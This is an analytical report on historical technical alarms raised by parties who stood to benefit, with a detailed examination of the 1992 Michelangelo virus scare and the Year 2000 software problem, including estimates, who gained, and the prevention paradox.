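# Historical precedents of technical alarms raised by parties who stood to benefit

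## What makes an interested warning hard to judge afterwards

A technical alarm is a public warning of harm that outsiders cannot easily check because doing so takes specialist knowledge or access. Most come from people who work close to the danger, such as antivirus programmers warning of computer viruses, biologists warning of their own experiments, or finance officials warning of failing banks. Their closeness makes them worth hearing, but it also tends to give them an interest in being believed. An interested party is a person or body that stands to gain money, funding, standing or control if people accept its warning, whether or not the gain is the motive.

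Outsiders may have little evidence for judging such a warning. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two developers of artificial intelligence, announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The secrecy has an obvious justification, since a published method would help attackers. The US government knew the details, so a few specialists with access could check the claims. The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, and it publicly called for a faster move to newer encryption standards. Everyone else could follow this official advice instead of relying only on two companies whose standing rises with the abilities of their models, but they still had to take the weaknesses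 themselves on trust.

Laypeople can sometimes judge an expert's statement later, even if they could not when it was made. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" for people who cannot tell whether it is true and "exoteric" for people who can, and notes that a statement can change from one to the other. In 2000, an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Laypeople can use such checks to build a track record for experts. Technical alarms are harder to check this way because, unlike eclipse predictions, they are meant to make people act, and those actions can change the outcome that would have tested the warning.

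People who raise an alarm can gain from it in several ways. The most familiar is sales, which matter most where one firm both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. Economists call such products "credence goods". Car repairs are an example, since customers cannot tell what they need and may not be able to verify what they got. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* lists the resulting abuses, including needless treatment and charging for better work than the seller did. Another gain is research money, and Goldman suggests that a whole field might habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, listed professional advancement and personal recognition alongside money among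 the interests that can sway a judgment. The history of alarms also includes gains in the form of rescue, as when a failing firm warns that its fall would ruin others and receives public money, and control over rules, as when a profession raises the alarm about its own work and then drafts the restrictions.

### Four questions that verdicts run together

People who look back on an alarm and call it "hype" or "vindicated" are usually answering four questions at once: whether the danger was real, whether the warner believed in it, whether the warner gained, and whether the response was proportionate. Any combination of answers is possible.

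A danger can be real even when the party warning of it stands to profit. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It disclosed at the same time that it was shorting the company's shares, so it would profit if their price fell (Fortune, 2017). The US government's industrial cybersecurity team nevertheless confirmed that the bedside transmitter that communicates with the implants did not verify the identity of the computers at either end of its connection, so a skilled attacker could get in between (ICS-CERT, *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)*, 2017). The team scored the flaw 8.9 out of 10 for severity.

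In the same case, the parties could agree that there was a danger and still disagree about whether it was serious enough to justify the remedy the warner asked for. Muddy Waters had predicted that St. Jude's devices could face a recall or a halt in sales. By January 2017 neither had happened, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*. St. Jude issued a software patch, regulators knew of no actual attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration told patients to keep using the transmitters because the health benefits outweighed the risk. MedSec, the security company whose research Muddy Waters had used in its report, replied that some of the remaining flaws were serious.

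A party can also profit from a warning it does not believe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the retailer Office Depot and its software supplier offered customers a free computer check that displayed "malware symptoms" whenever the customer answered yes to any of four opening questions, such as whether the machine ran slowly. The FTC said the scan itself did not affect that result. Repairs could cost hundreds of dollars. According to the FTC, a Seattle-area television station reported in late 2016 that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers, and Office Depot suspended the program. The companies settled for $35 million, so no court tried the allegations.

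Employees in the same shops could also sincerely believe a warning when there was no danger. One employee complained to management in 2012 of "being TRICKED into lying" to customers. A colleague who never noticed the trick would have passed on the same baseless warning in good faith. Some customers who ticked a box presumably did have an infected machine, so the warning they received was true even though nothing in the scan supported it.

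### Lies, mistakes and convenient beliefs

A strategic alarm is one that a warner issues or exaggerates for gain, beyond what he or she believes. The Office Depot check, as the FTC described it, is a pure case. Mixed cases are probably more common, such as when a warner believes in a danger but still doubles the estimate for the press. A sincere alarm is one that the warner believes. It may still be wrong for ordinary reasons that need not involve money, such as thin data or a bad model, and this is sincere error.

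Motivated reasoning, which is honest belief biased by what it would be convenient to believe, lies between the two. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the psychological experiments and proposed that people who want a certain conclusion search memory for facts and rules that would support it, and accept it only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Students who hope to do well, for example, recall past successes more readily than failures and do not notice that their search was one-sided. People still often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. On this account, interest should distort judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for a technical alarm before the event.

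Kunda also recorded an objection that applies to any attempt to diagnose motivated reasoning from outside. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people may reach self-serving conclusions merely because those conclusions fit what they already believed. For example, someone who has studied smallpox for twenty years may overestimate its danger without being influenced by the prospect of a grant.

The Institute of Medicine committee thought that outsiders usually cannot tell afterwards whether an interest influenced a professional decision, because such decisions rest on many small judgments and even a full review would seldom reveal the motive. It therefore defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. Under this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, and pointing it out does not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

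The risk does show up across many studies. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The difference may reflect bias, or it may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. It isn't possible to tell from these percentages how much each contributes.

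Interest also affects how much weight a listener should give to agreement among experts. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the chance of agreement is 80% either way, the second opinion adds nothing. Agreement among ten specialists who depend on the same source of funds may therefore count for less than agreement among ten independent ones.

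The rule also applies to a single warner. If a seller would sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the alarm gives listeners no information, so it should leave their view of the danger unchanged. The seller's profit is therefore no reason to think the danger is false, though people often treat it as one.

### Statements against interest

Lawyers have long judged whether a speaker believed a remark partly by whether it went against the speaker's interest. American courts generally exclude hearsay, roughly a report of what someone said outside the courtroom, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows certain remarks by a speaker who cannot testify. The remark must have been so contrary to the speaker's own financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In Williamson v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court reasoned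 that even people "who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves falsely.

Historians can borrow the idea of a statement against interest, which harms its maker if others believe it and so is harder to explain by gain. When St. Jude accepted that its transmitter had a flaw, the admission carried more weight than the short-seller's accusation had. But such a statement is evidence of what the speaker believes, and people can sincerely believe something false even when it harms them greatly. The harm also has to be real, and St. Jude made its admission while regulators were already investigating. In Williamson, the Court read the rule narrowly, so a damaging remark does not make the rest of the speaker's account admissible. Similarly, a warner's concession of one awkward fact does not make the rest of the warning more credible.

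### The prevention paradox

Even when we know whether the warner was sincere, we may not know whether the danger was real, because a danger that people successfully avert looks afterwards like one that never existed. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if no one had acted on the warning. This report calls this problem the prevention paradox, although writers on disaster planning often say "preparedness paradox". Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" to mean that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at modest risk.

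A small calculation shows how much a quiet outcome can reveal. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual case. Suppose that at the outset the danger is as likely to be real as not. Suppose too that a real danger, once people have fixed it, passes quietly 90% of the time, while a false one always does. People apply the fix, and nothing happens. The probability that the danger was real is now

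(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%.

If 100 of 200 alarms are real and 100 are false, and 90 of the real ones and all of the false ones pass without incident after the fix, then real dangers lie behind 90 of the 190 uneventful outcomes, or about 47%. Someone who initially put the chance that an alarm was real at 50% would therefore lower it by only about three points after seeing nothing happen. That is far too small a change to justify announcing that the alarm was a hoax, and an uneventful outcome doesn't show that the fix prevented a disaster either.

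Now suppose that some places ignored the warning, and that a real danger would have left such places quiet only 20% of the time. If they too stay quiet, the sum becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%.

In the untreated places, only 20 of the 100 real dangers would have passed unnoticed, compared with all 100 of the false ones. If those places faced the same danger to begin with, seeing no harm there counts heavily against the warning.

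The result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If the fix were so patchy that a real danger passed quietly only half the time, a quiet outcome would lower the probability that the danger was real to about 33%. A warner who insists that the remedy worked almost perfectly therefore also implies, perhaps without noticing, that a quiet outcome could hardly have counted against the warning. That alone is reason to seek independent evidence of how well the remedy worked.

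### Six cases and the evidence for each

The six alarms below differ in the kind of gain at stake and in the traces they left behind.

| Case | Who warned | Of what | What they stood to gain | Remedy they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | Antivirus companies and researchers | A virus that would overwrite data on infected computers on 6 March | Software sales, publicity | Scanning computers before that date |
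| Year 2000 problem, 1990s | Programmers, consultants, technology firms | Failures in software that stored years as two digits | Fees, sales, standing | Inspecting and repairing systems before 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Harmful organisms from experiments that combined genes of different species | A leading say in the rules for their own work | A pause on some experiments, then safety guidelines |
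| Bioterrorism, after 2001 | Biodefence researchers, advisers, officials | Attacks with anthrax, smallpox or other agents | Research money, budgets, contracts | Public spending on research, vaccines and drug stockpiles |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Treasury and central bank officials, financial firms | Collapse of the financial system | Public money for the firms, new powers for the Treasury | A $700 billion fund to buy troubled assets |
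| Climate change, 1970s onward | Climate scientists | Warming from greenhouse gases | Research money and influence, according to critics | Cuts in emissions |

The Michelangelo warning named a day and a kind of damage that owners would notice, so counts of damaged machines can test it fairly directly. The Year 2000 problem also had a date, but so many organisations repaired their systems in advance that a count of failures alone cannot show whether the warning was exaggerated or the repairs worked, a difficulty known as the prevention paradox. Countries and firms prepared to very different degrees, so comparing them provides a natural experiment, in which groups receive different treatment without a researcher assigning it. This comparison is the closest historical equivalent to the untreated places in the calculation.

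Much of the dispute over recombinant DNA concerns motive. The biologists asked for a halt to their own experiments, which looks like a statement against interest. Letters and meeting records from the time help show what they wanted, which later accident figures cannot do. With bioterrorism, by contrast, outcomes reveal little about whether the warnings were right, because large attacks are rare and governments keep much of their intelligence secret. Budgets and contracts do show who gained and how far the response grew, and threat assessments show what information officials had.

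The 2008 rescue covered a single national economy, with no identical economy left unrescued for comparison. Official records preserve some of what policymakers told one another in private, but economists can only estimate what would have happened without the rescue. Climate scientists, by contrast, have published numerical forecasts for long enough that others can check them against measured temperatures. Global emissions kept rising through those decades, so nobody can excuse a failed forecast of warming by claiming that prevention worked.

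## A dated prediction checked by counting: the Michelangelo virus of 1992

Michelangelo was a computer virus that erased data on IBM-compatible personal computers on 6 March each year. In early 1992 newspapers and television reported that it had infected as many as five million machines. On 6 March that year, between a few thousand and ten thousand computers lost data.

### How the virus worked

When a PC of that period started up from a floppy disk, it ran whatever code was in the disk's first sector, the boot sector, which is where a boot-sector virus hides. Cluley describes the usual accident in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*. Someone left an infected floppy in the drive overnight, and the next morning the PC tried to start from it. The screen showed a routine "non-system disk" error, but by then the virus had copied itself to the hard disk's master boot record, which the PC ran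 at every later start. From then on, the virus infected every writable floppy the user accessed, so it could spread only as fast as people passed disks to one another.

Most such viruses did little harm, but if someone started an infected machine on 6 March of any year, Michelangelo overwrote critical data, including the table a disk needs to locate its files. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that recovering the files would be very difficult. The virus displayed no messages, so most owners would not know they had it. A machine that stayed off all day on 6 March was safe, and Virus Bulletin (1992), a trade journal, reported that a bug stopped the virus from triggering on most older "XT" models.

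### From a range to a headline

The story took off on 28 January 1992, when news agencies reported that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected PCs. The next day the United Press agency quoted John McAfee, whose company McAfee Associates was a leading seller of antivirus software. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a scornful but carefully dated timeline of the coverage, records him as saying that Michelangelo made up 14% of infection reports, about 6,000 in the previous year. McAfee added that each report stood for a site, which might have one infected machine or 100, so his figures implied between 6,000 and 600,000 infected computers.

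The estimates then diverged enormously. Most of those below come from Rosenberger's timeline. David Stang's comes from *'Michelangelo' Scare Stirs Fears About Computer Viruses* (Burgess, 1992), a front-page Washington Post article, and his association's upper limit comes from *Virus Doesn't Live Up to Its Billing* (Roanoke Times, 1992).

| Date in 1992 | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | John McAfee, quoted by Reuters | Five million computers infected worldwide |
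| 17 February | David Stang, National Computer Security Association | Any virus at all on about 1 in 1,000 PCs at large companies, with Michelangelo a tiny fraction of those |
| 21 February | Tori Case, Central Point Software, a rival of McAfee | As many as five million, 500,000 of them in the US |
| 2 March | John McAfee, on the "Today" television show | "Over a million" infected |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | 15% of PCs in Germany, 25% in the US, 30% in Britain |
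| Published 7 March | National Computer Security Association | At most 20,000 damaged if nobody took precautions |
| 6 March | John McAfee, quoted by Reuters | At least 10,000 hit |

McAfee later said that reporters had misrepresented him. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, an article for the American Journalism Review, quotes him as saying he had told them "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick." Aryeh Goretsky, who worked for McAfee at the time, remembers a wider range. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* reprints his account, in which a reporter asked for an estimate and McAfee replied that he didn't know, that it could be 5,000 or five million, and that nobody could be certain without data. Goretsky published this about a former employer some eighteen years later. The two men disagree about the lower figure, but both versions amount to McAfee admitting that he didn't know.

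Other things McAfee said fit badly with that. On "Today" he stated flatly that "there are over a million systems infected now". He also told Smith that the five million figure was based on a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. There were about 60 million IBM-compatible PCs in the world, so 15% would have been nine million, and someone who trusted the study would hardly have offered 50,000 as a serious possibility. The study may be a confusion of two separate sources, though this is only a guess. McAfee had earlier given 14% as the virus's share of infection *reports*, and the research firm Dataquest had recently surveyed about 600 companies on viruses of every kind.

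Whatever McAfee said, news reports soon dropped the lower end of the range. On 2 March the Associated Press wrote that the virus lay dormant in "an estimated 5 million" computers, and television newsreaders repeated it. The same morning USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992), a news digest, carried the heading "FIVE MILLION ARE INFECTED". It credited the number to Ken Danielsen of the New Jersey Institute of Technology and did not mention McAfee. Readers who had also seen Central Point's estimate might reasonably have thought that three experts agreed. If all three were passing on one man's guess, which seems likely, their agreement was no stronger evidence than the second opinion in Goldman's example, which came from an expert who would agree whether or not the claim was true.

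Some journalists were more cautious. Burgess wrote in mid-February that it was unclear whether large numbers of machines carried the virus, and that past scares had often proved overblown. His article also quoted Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant who had helped publicise the virus by repeatedly calling the media. Tibor admitted that he had partly hoped to drum up business, but said the calls had brought him only one client. The Associated Press changed the tone of its coverage on 4 March, after angry calls from virus specialists. "Some of us in the press were suckered," its deputy business editor told Smith. A warning didn't need an estimate of how many machines had the virus, and the CERT Coordination Center gave none when it advised every site to test for it before 6 March.

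### Counting the damage

On the day, AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. A spokesman for Carnegie Mellon University, whose emergency team had worked against the virus, described "a pretty low level of infection" in the Stars and Stripes' *Computer virus damage minimal* (1992). An expert cited in USA Today the following Monday put the worldwide total at about 2,000 reports of damage by late that Friday. A helpline in Johannesburg reported that around 1,350 computers had been hit in South Africa.

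The totals that later writers repeat rest on weak evidence. McAfee got his 10,000 by counting calls from victims and guessing that the callers were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Alan Solomon, who ran a rival British company, estimated 5,000 to 10,000, but the Infosecurity Magazine columnist who reports this figure does not know how he reached it. Reporters from the Associated Press and USA Today could find only a few thousand cases, including 2,400 wrongly attributed to the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The institute had 400 machines infected with viruses of any kind, few of them with Michelangelo.

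Victims who told nobody are missing from all these counts. On the other hand, Cluley, then a programmer at Solomon's company, recalls that it heard of a few dozen cases and could not be sure even of those, because anyone whose computer failed that day was likely to blame the virus. If the true number lay between 2,000 and 10,000, five million was 500 to 2,500 times too high as a forecast of damage. Even if the 10,000 missed nine victims in ten, the forecast would still have been 50 times too high.

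### What IBM had measured

A count of ruined disks does not show how many machines carried the virus beforehand. The best evidence of that comes from IBM, where Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White had spent years tracking infections among several hundred thousand PCs in organisations they thought typical of large companies. Users there ran antivirus software and reported each infection to a central office, which recorded the date, the virus and the number of machines. Kephart and White found, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, that about 0.1% of these PCs caught a virus of any kind from outside during the last three months of 1991. Outbreaks averaged only 1.6 machines in 1991, down from 3.4 when the companies were first setting up their defences.

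White, Kephart and Chess (1995) wrote in *Computer Viruses* that infection reports in the same population rose to a record in the fortnight before 6 March because so many people were looking. Those people found an older virus called Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. The IBM group had estimated at the time that Michelangelo would destroy the data on about as many systems as would suffer an ordinary hard-disk crash on 6 March.

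Their chart allows a rough estimate of Michelangelo infections. Its scale for that fortnight goes up to 0.4 outbreaks per 1,000 PCs for all viruses combined. Since Stoned was three times as common as Michelangelo, Michelangelo can have caused at most a quarter of those outbreaks, or 0.1 per 1,000 PCs. At the older average of 3.4 machines per outbreak, that makes 0.34 infected PCs per 1,000, or about 20,000 among 60 million. Five million infections would have meant 83 per 1,000, roughly 245 times as many. The true worldwide figure was probably above 20,000, because homes and universities were less well protected than IBM's sample, but it is hard to believe it was hundreds of times higher.

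IBM's researchers also had a commercial interest, since the company produced a virus scanner. Playing down the danger did not serve that interest, so it is hard to attribute their low estimate to a profit motive.

Kephart and White also showed how misreading a sound survey could exaggerate the virus problem. Dataquest had found that 63% of the companies it surveyed had encountered a virus on at least one computer. The New York Times reported this as 63% of 600,000 individual computer users. But a company with many PCs is almost certain to encounter a virus eventually. At the rate Kephart and White derived for 1990, an organisation with 100 PCs had a 4% chance of at least one outbreak that year, and one with 10,000 PCs had a 98.5% chance. They estimated that confusing companies with computers had made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

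The virus really was common in some places, too. Inspectors at a computer fair in Havana that February checked 214 hard disks and 1,110 floppies and found 75 infections, of which 27 were Michelangelo. Virus Bulletin's correspondent concluded that if the virus was so prevalent in Cuba, 6 March would be "a day of reckoning worldwide". An American security firm told Burgess that about 70% of the 300 PCs at one federal agency had it. Viruses that spread by floppy disk cluster among people who share disks, so someone who had seen one of these clusters could sincerely estimate a very large total number of infections.

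### Who gained from the scare

Quittner (1992) reported in *Software Hard Sell*, an investigation for New York Newsday, that sales of antivirus software rose 3,000% at Egghead, the largest discount software retailer in the US, and fivefold for Symantec's Norton product. Customers of the online service CompuServe downloaded antivirus programs 49,000 times in a week, which earned CompuServe more than $100,000 in connection fees.

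Several companies gave tools away. Symantec said that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free Michelangelo remover. The giveaway was generous but also good marketing, because the program checked only for Michelangelo and anyone who wanted fuller protection still had to buy it. Quittner thought the giveaways helped sell the general packages.

McAfee insisted that the scare had left him worse off. He said he had never contacted a reporter and that his staff had spent their time advising people who did not pay. This is partly plausible, because he distributed much of his software as shareware, which people could copy freely and pay for later if they found it useful, and only about a tenth of shareware users ever paid. But he also sold licences to companies for between $3,250 and $20,000. He would not disclose his sales, but his sales agent for the mid-Atlantic states told Quittner that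 at one point during the scare callers could not get through.

McAfee had a larger stake in his company's reputation than in any effect the scare had on his income that month. The company had recently received $10 million from venture capitalists who, he said, were waiting to sell stock to the public. It went public that October and raised $42 million. Cluley has no doubt that the publicity helped, but it is unclear how much. Smith reported that the company already expected more than $20 million in revenue that year, and it might well have sold shares anyway.

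### Could the clean-up explain the gap?

When asked on 6 March whether he had overstated the danger, McAfee replied that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. Many others agreed, including California's computer information manager and a USA Today reporter who had covered the story. They were relying on the prevention paradox, but we have enough numbers in this case to test their defence.

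If McAfee's own count of 10,000 ruined machines is right, the number originally infected depends on what share of infected machines escaped damage. A machine could escape because someone had removed the virus, it stayed off, or it was an old XT.

| Share of infected machines that escaped | Number infected at the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 |
| 99.8% | 5,000,000 |

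For the estimate of five million infected machines to be right, 499 of every 500 must have escaped, most of them within about a month of the first big headlines. Symantec's 250,000 free copies would have dealt with only 5% of them if each copy had cleaned one infected PC, though one copy could clean many machines and many other programs were available. But owners had to find the virus before they could remove it, so if they had removed millions of copies of Michelangelo, the companies in IBM's sample should have found it in great numbers during that fortnight. They mostly found Stoned. According to Reuters, McAfee was receiving about 120 reports of Michelangelo a day in early March, a rate that comes to 3,600 in a month.

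A more modest version of the defence is sound. White and colleagues accept that the search reduced the world's virus population for a while, and the publicity must have led some people to save their files. If nine in ten infected machines escaped damage, 100,000 were infected to begin with and the publicity may have saved tens of thousands of hard disks, but the famous estimate would still have been 50 times too high. The IBM group judged that people had spent "vast sums of money and time" on a much smaller threat than they had been led to expect.

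### Error or exaggeration

The counts show that the published figure was far too high, but not whether McAfee believed it. His financial interest and his unqualified "over a million" on television both suggest that he was exaggerating. So does the fact that others in the trade rejected such claims, even though they also had products to sell. Solomon dismissed the talk of millions at the time, and Peter Tippett, who chaired another antivirus company, said that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus.

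Yet one of the largest estimates came from Brunnstein, an academic whose centre gave its removal program away and received 28 mailbags of requests for it. His estimate for the US was 25%, or about 15 million machines. He may have enjoyed the attention, but he had no comparable sales to protect. McAfee could also have overestimated honestly, because the people who called him were the ones with infected computers, which would have made the virus look far more common than it was.

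The infection reports his company received in February 1992, or the study of 600 sites if there was one, might show what evidence he had when he spoke, but they may no longer exist. In WeLiveSecurity's *Aryeh's mousing memoirs* (2010), Goretsky said he wished the company had kept better backups, because a lot of material from those years was never saved or had since been lost.

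## Comparing the prepared with the unprepared: the Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, arose because much of the world's software stored years as two digits and could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion finding and repairing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger was always small.

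Those who think the danger was small point to the countries, small firms and schools that did little and also had few problems.

### How two digits gave wrong answers

Business programmers in the 1960s left the "19" out of dates because they kept data on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was expensive. Few expected their programs to last until 2000. Bowen (2015) uses his own age as an example. A program that subtracted his two-digit year of birth from the current year calculated 95 − 70 = 25 in 1995. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 70 = −70, and would either stop with an error or treat him as minus 70 years old.

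Interest goes wrong in the same way. Suppose a bank pays 5% simple interest on £1,000 that a customer deposits in July 1999. A year later it owes £50. A program that subtracts 99 from 00 gets a term of −99 years and interest of −£4,950. The bank then charges the customer £4,950, or pays the customer that amount if the program ignores the minus sign. Both kinds of mistake happened. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, mentions people who were billed for interest since 1900 and at least one person who was briefly rich for the same reason.

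Programs that calculated future dates could fail well before 2000. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalled working at a bank in 1986 when his manager noticed that its new accounting software used two-digit years. The software would mishandle 180-day deposits starting 180 days before the end of 1999, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. How such programs performed in 1999 therefore offered some evidence of how bad 2000 would be.

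The most thorough repair was date expansion, in which programmers changed every program and file to hold four-digit years. It was expensive because systems that exchanged dates all had to change together. Windowing was cheaper. It kept the two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Under that rule, the deposit runs from 1999 to 2000 and earns its £50, but a customer born in 1915 is treated as born in 2015. The rule also stops working in 2020. Ambasna-Jones's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* quotes an estimate that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing. Many companies bought new systems instead of repairing old ones.

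### Who raised the alarm

The first people to warn of the problem had little to gain. Robert Bemer, who helped develop the business programming language COBOL, published warnings in 1971 and 1979, before there was a market for repairs. Anderson's manager told his superiors in 1986 that the bank would have at most four years to use its new system before having to start removing it. They were furious, and he resigned the following February.

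By the mid-1990s, warning about the Year 2000 problem had become lucrative. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993 and went on to lecture about the danger. Consultants earned money from articles, lectures and advice websites, according to Roger Smith's *Y2K "Crisis"* (2023). Gartner, a research and consulting firm, supplied widely quoted forecasts of costs and failures. Its competitor Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to the Archives of IT. Authors sold books such as *Time Bomb 2000*. A British trade association for software companies co-sponsored Taskforce 2000, which campaigned to make businesses aware of the problem.

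Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte for several years, so his account of how sellers behaved goes partly against his own interest. He says that suppliers and consultants often recommended replacing systems because replacement was more profitable for them. Some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment as safe for 2000, although they knew the equipment had never contained a clock. Steve Ingram, a Deloitte director, told Ambasna-Jones that "you could charge a premium for the software" and for services, provided the seller met the deadline.

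Many who did the repairs earned nothing extra. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), a project manager in Dallas, wrote that companies "drafted" most of their staff into the work and that few enjoyed it. Contract programmers made good money, but salaried employees put their lives on hold. KQED quotes a remark from *Wired* magazine that the people taking Y2K most seriously were specialised technicians, not laypeople.

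Much of the fear was evidently sincere. Anderson was by then a Cambridge academic with no Y2K product to sell, and in 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because he thought the bug might cause civil unrest. But sincere specialists can still misjudge the scale of a problem. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, suggested that the field's gurus had come to expect disaster because clients called them in only when a project was in trouble. The callers who reported Michelangelo to John McAfee may have misled him in the same way.

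### What the work cost

The usual figures come from several bodies that counted different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
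| Gartner | World | $300 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Only the first of these cost estimates is based on something like a budget. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that there was no agreed method, and that many organisations multiplied their lines of code by a price per line, often one dollar. Gartner and IDC also sold advice on technology spending.

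The totals also include some new hardware and software that companies would otherwise have bought later, as the Commerce Department pointed out. So $300 billion probably overstates what the alarm cost the world, though nobody knows by how much.

### The places that did little

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the fullest case against the spending. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in newspapers in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, so his own reputation was at stake too. He thinks most of the money was wasted and that "fix on failure", repairing faults after they appear, as organisations do with other bugs, would have been enough for most systems.

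Italy is his main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000 advised British travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe and most poor countries did even less to prepare. None of these countries suffered serious disruption, and small businesses and schools that had not prepared had few problems when they reopened in January. In the United States, about a third of small businesses had made no preparations, according to Roger Smith.

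Anderson had noticed the same contrast beforehand. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which had similar equipment, did nothing. "They could not both be right!" he wrote. His local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England was spending about 1% of that.

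Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted the quiet outcome. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so by the same estimate none should have been expected to fail in 2000. The argument's weakness is that it relies on reports, and companies rarely announce their breakdowns. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, said that more than 70% of companies in surveys had experienced Y2K glitches before the rollover, almost all of them unknown to the public. The council offered this to explain why so few small businesses reported trouble in January. As Quiggin notes, it also suggests that those businesses had waited to fix faults until they caused failures, and had suffered no serious harm.

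Forecasts of failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests pointed to 0.001%. For a plant with 100,000 chips, this reduced the expected number of failures from 2,000–3,000 to one. These chips had inspired the most frightening predictions because people could not reprogram many of them without replacing the equipment.

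### A survey finished before the date

Anderson dated his study of Cambridge University 11 December 1999, so he wrote it without hindsight. The university's more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges made a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations. Some treated patients, some ran particle accelerators, and some operated much like hotels. Each unit listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and tested them or asked the supplier about them.

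Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones were PCs that only needed their date reset in January. Some faults did not matter to the users. One heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors interpreted the tape immediately and did not keep it in the patient's record. Faults in a few home-made scientific instruments would inconvenience only the researchers who had built them. The university had to replace some laboratory counters, alarms and door-entry systems, but Anderson judged that none of their faults would have caused a catastrophe if missed. If an electronic lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. Departments also padded their lists, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

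Anderson concluded that if the university had done nothing, it "would not have been much worse off". But he also found that some systems, including all the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without new software from their manufacturers. The university's own effort achieved little partly because the manufacturers had already done the work. His finding therefore supports the small business owner who did nothing, but it doesn't show that the manufacturers could have done nothing too.

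He changed his mind because of the survey. In July 1998 he had told the university that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of significant local disruption and a 60% chance of harm from business failures abroad, leaving a 20% chance of no measurable damage. By December 1999 he thought the risks to Britain were minor, although he still worried that a large bank might fail. He complained that his earlier warnings had received "massive coverage" while journalists found his reassurance boring.

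### The engineers' reply

People who worked on the repairs tend to be certain that the work mattered. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, testified in early 2000 that he did not know "a single person working on Y2K" who thought they had not avoided a major risk of systemic failure, according to Newsday. People who had prevented a disaster would probably feel this certain, but so would people who had spent years on the work, so the specific replies to the critics are more useful.

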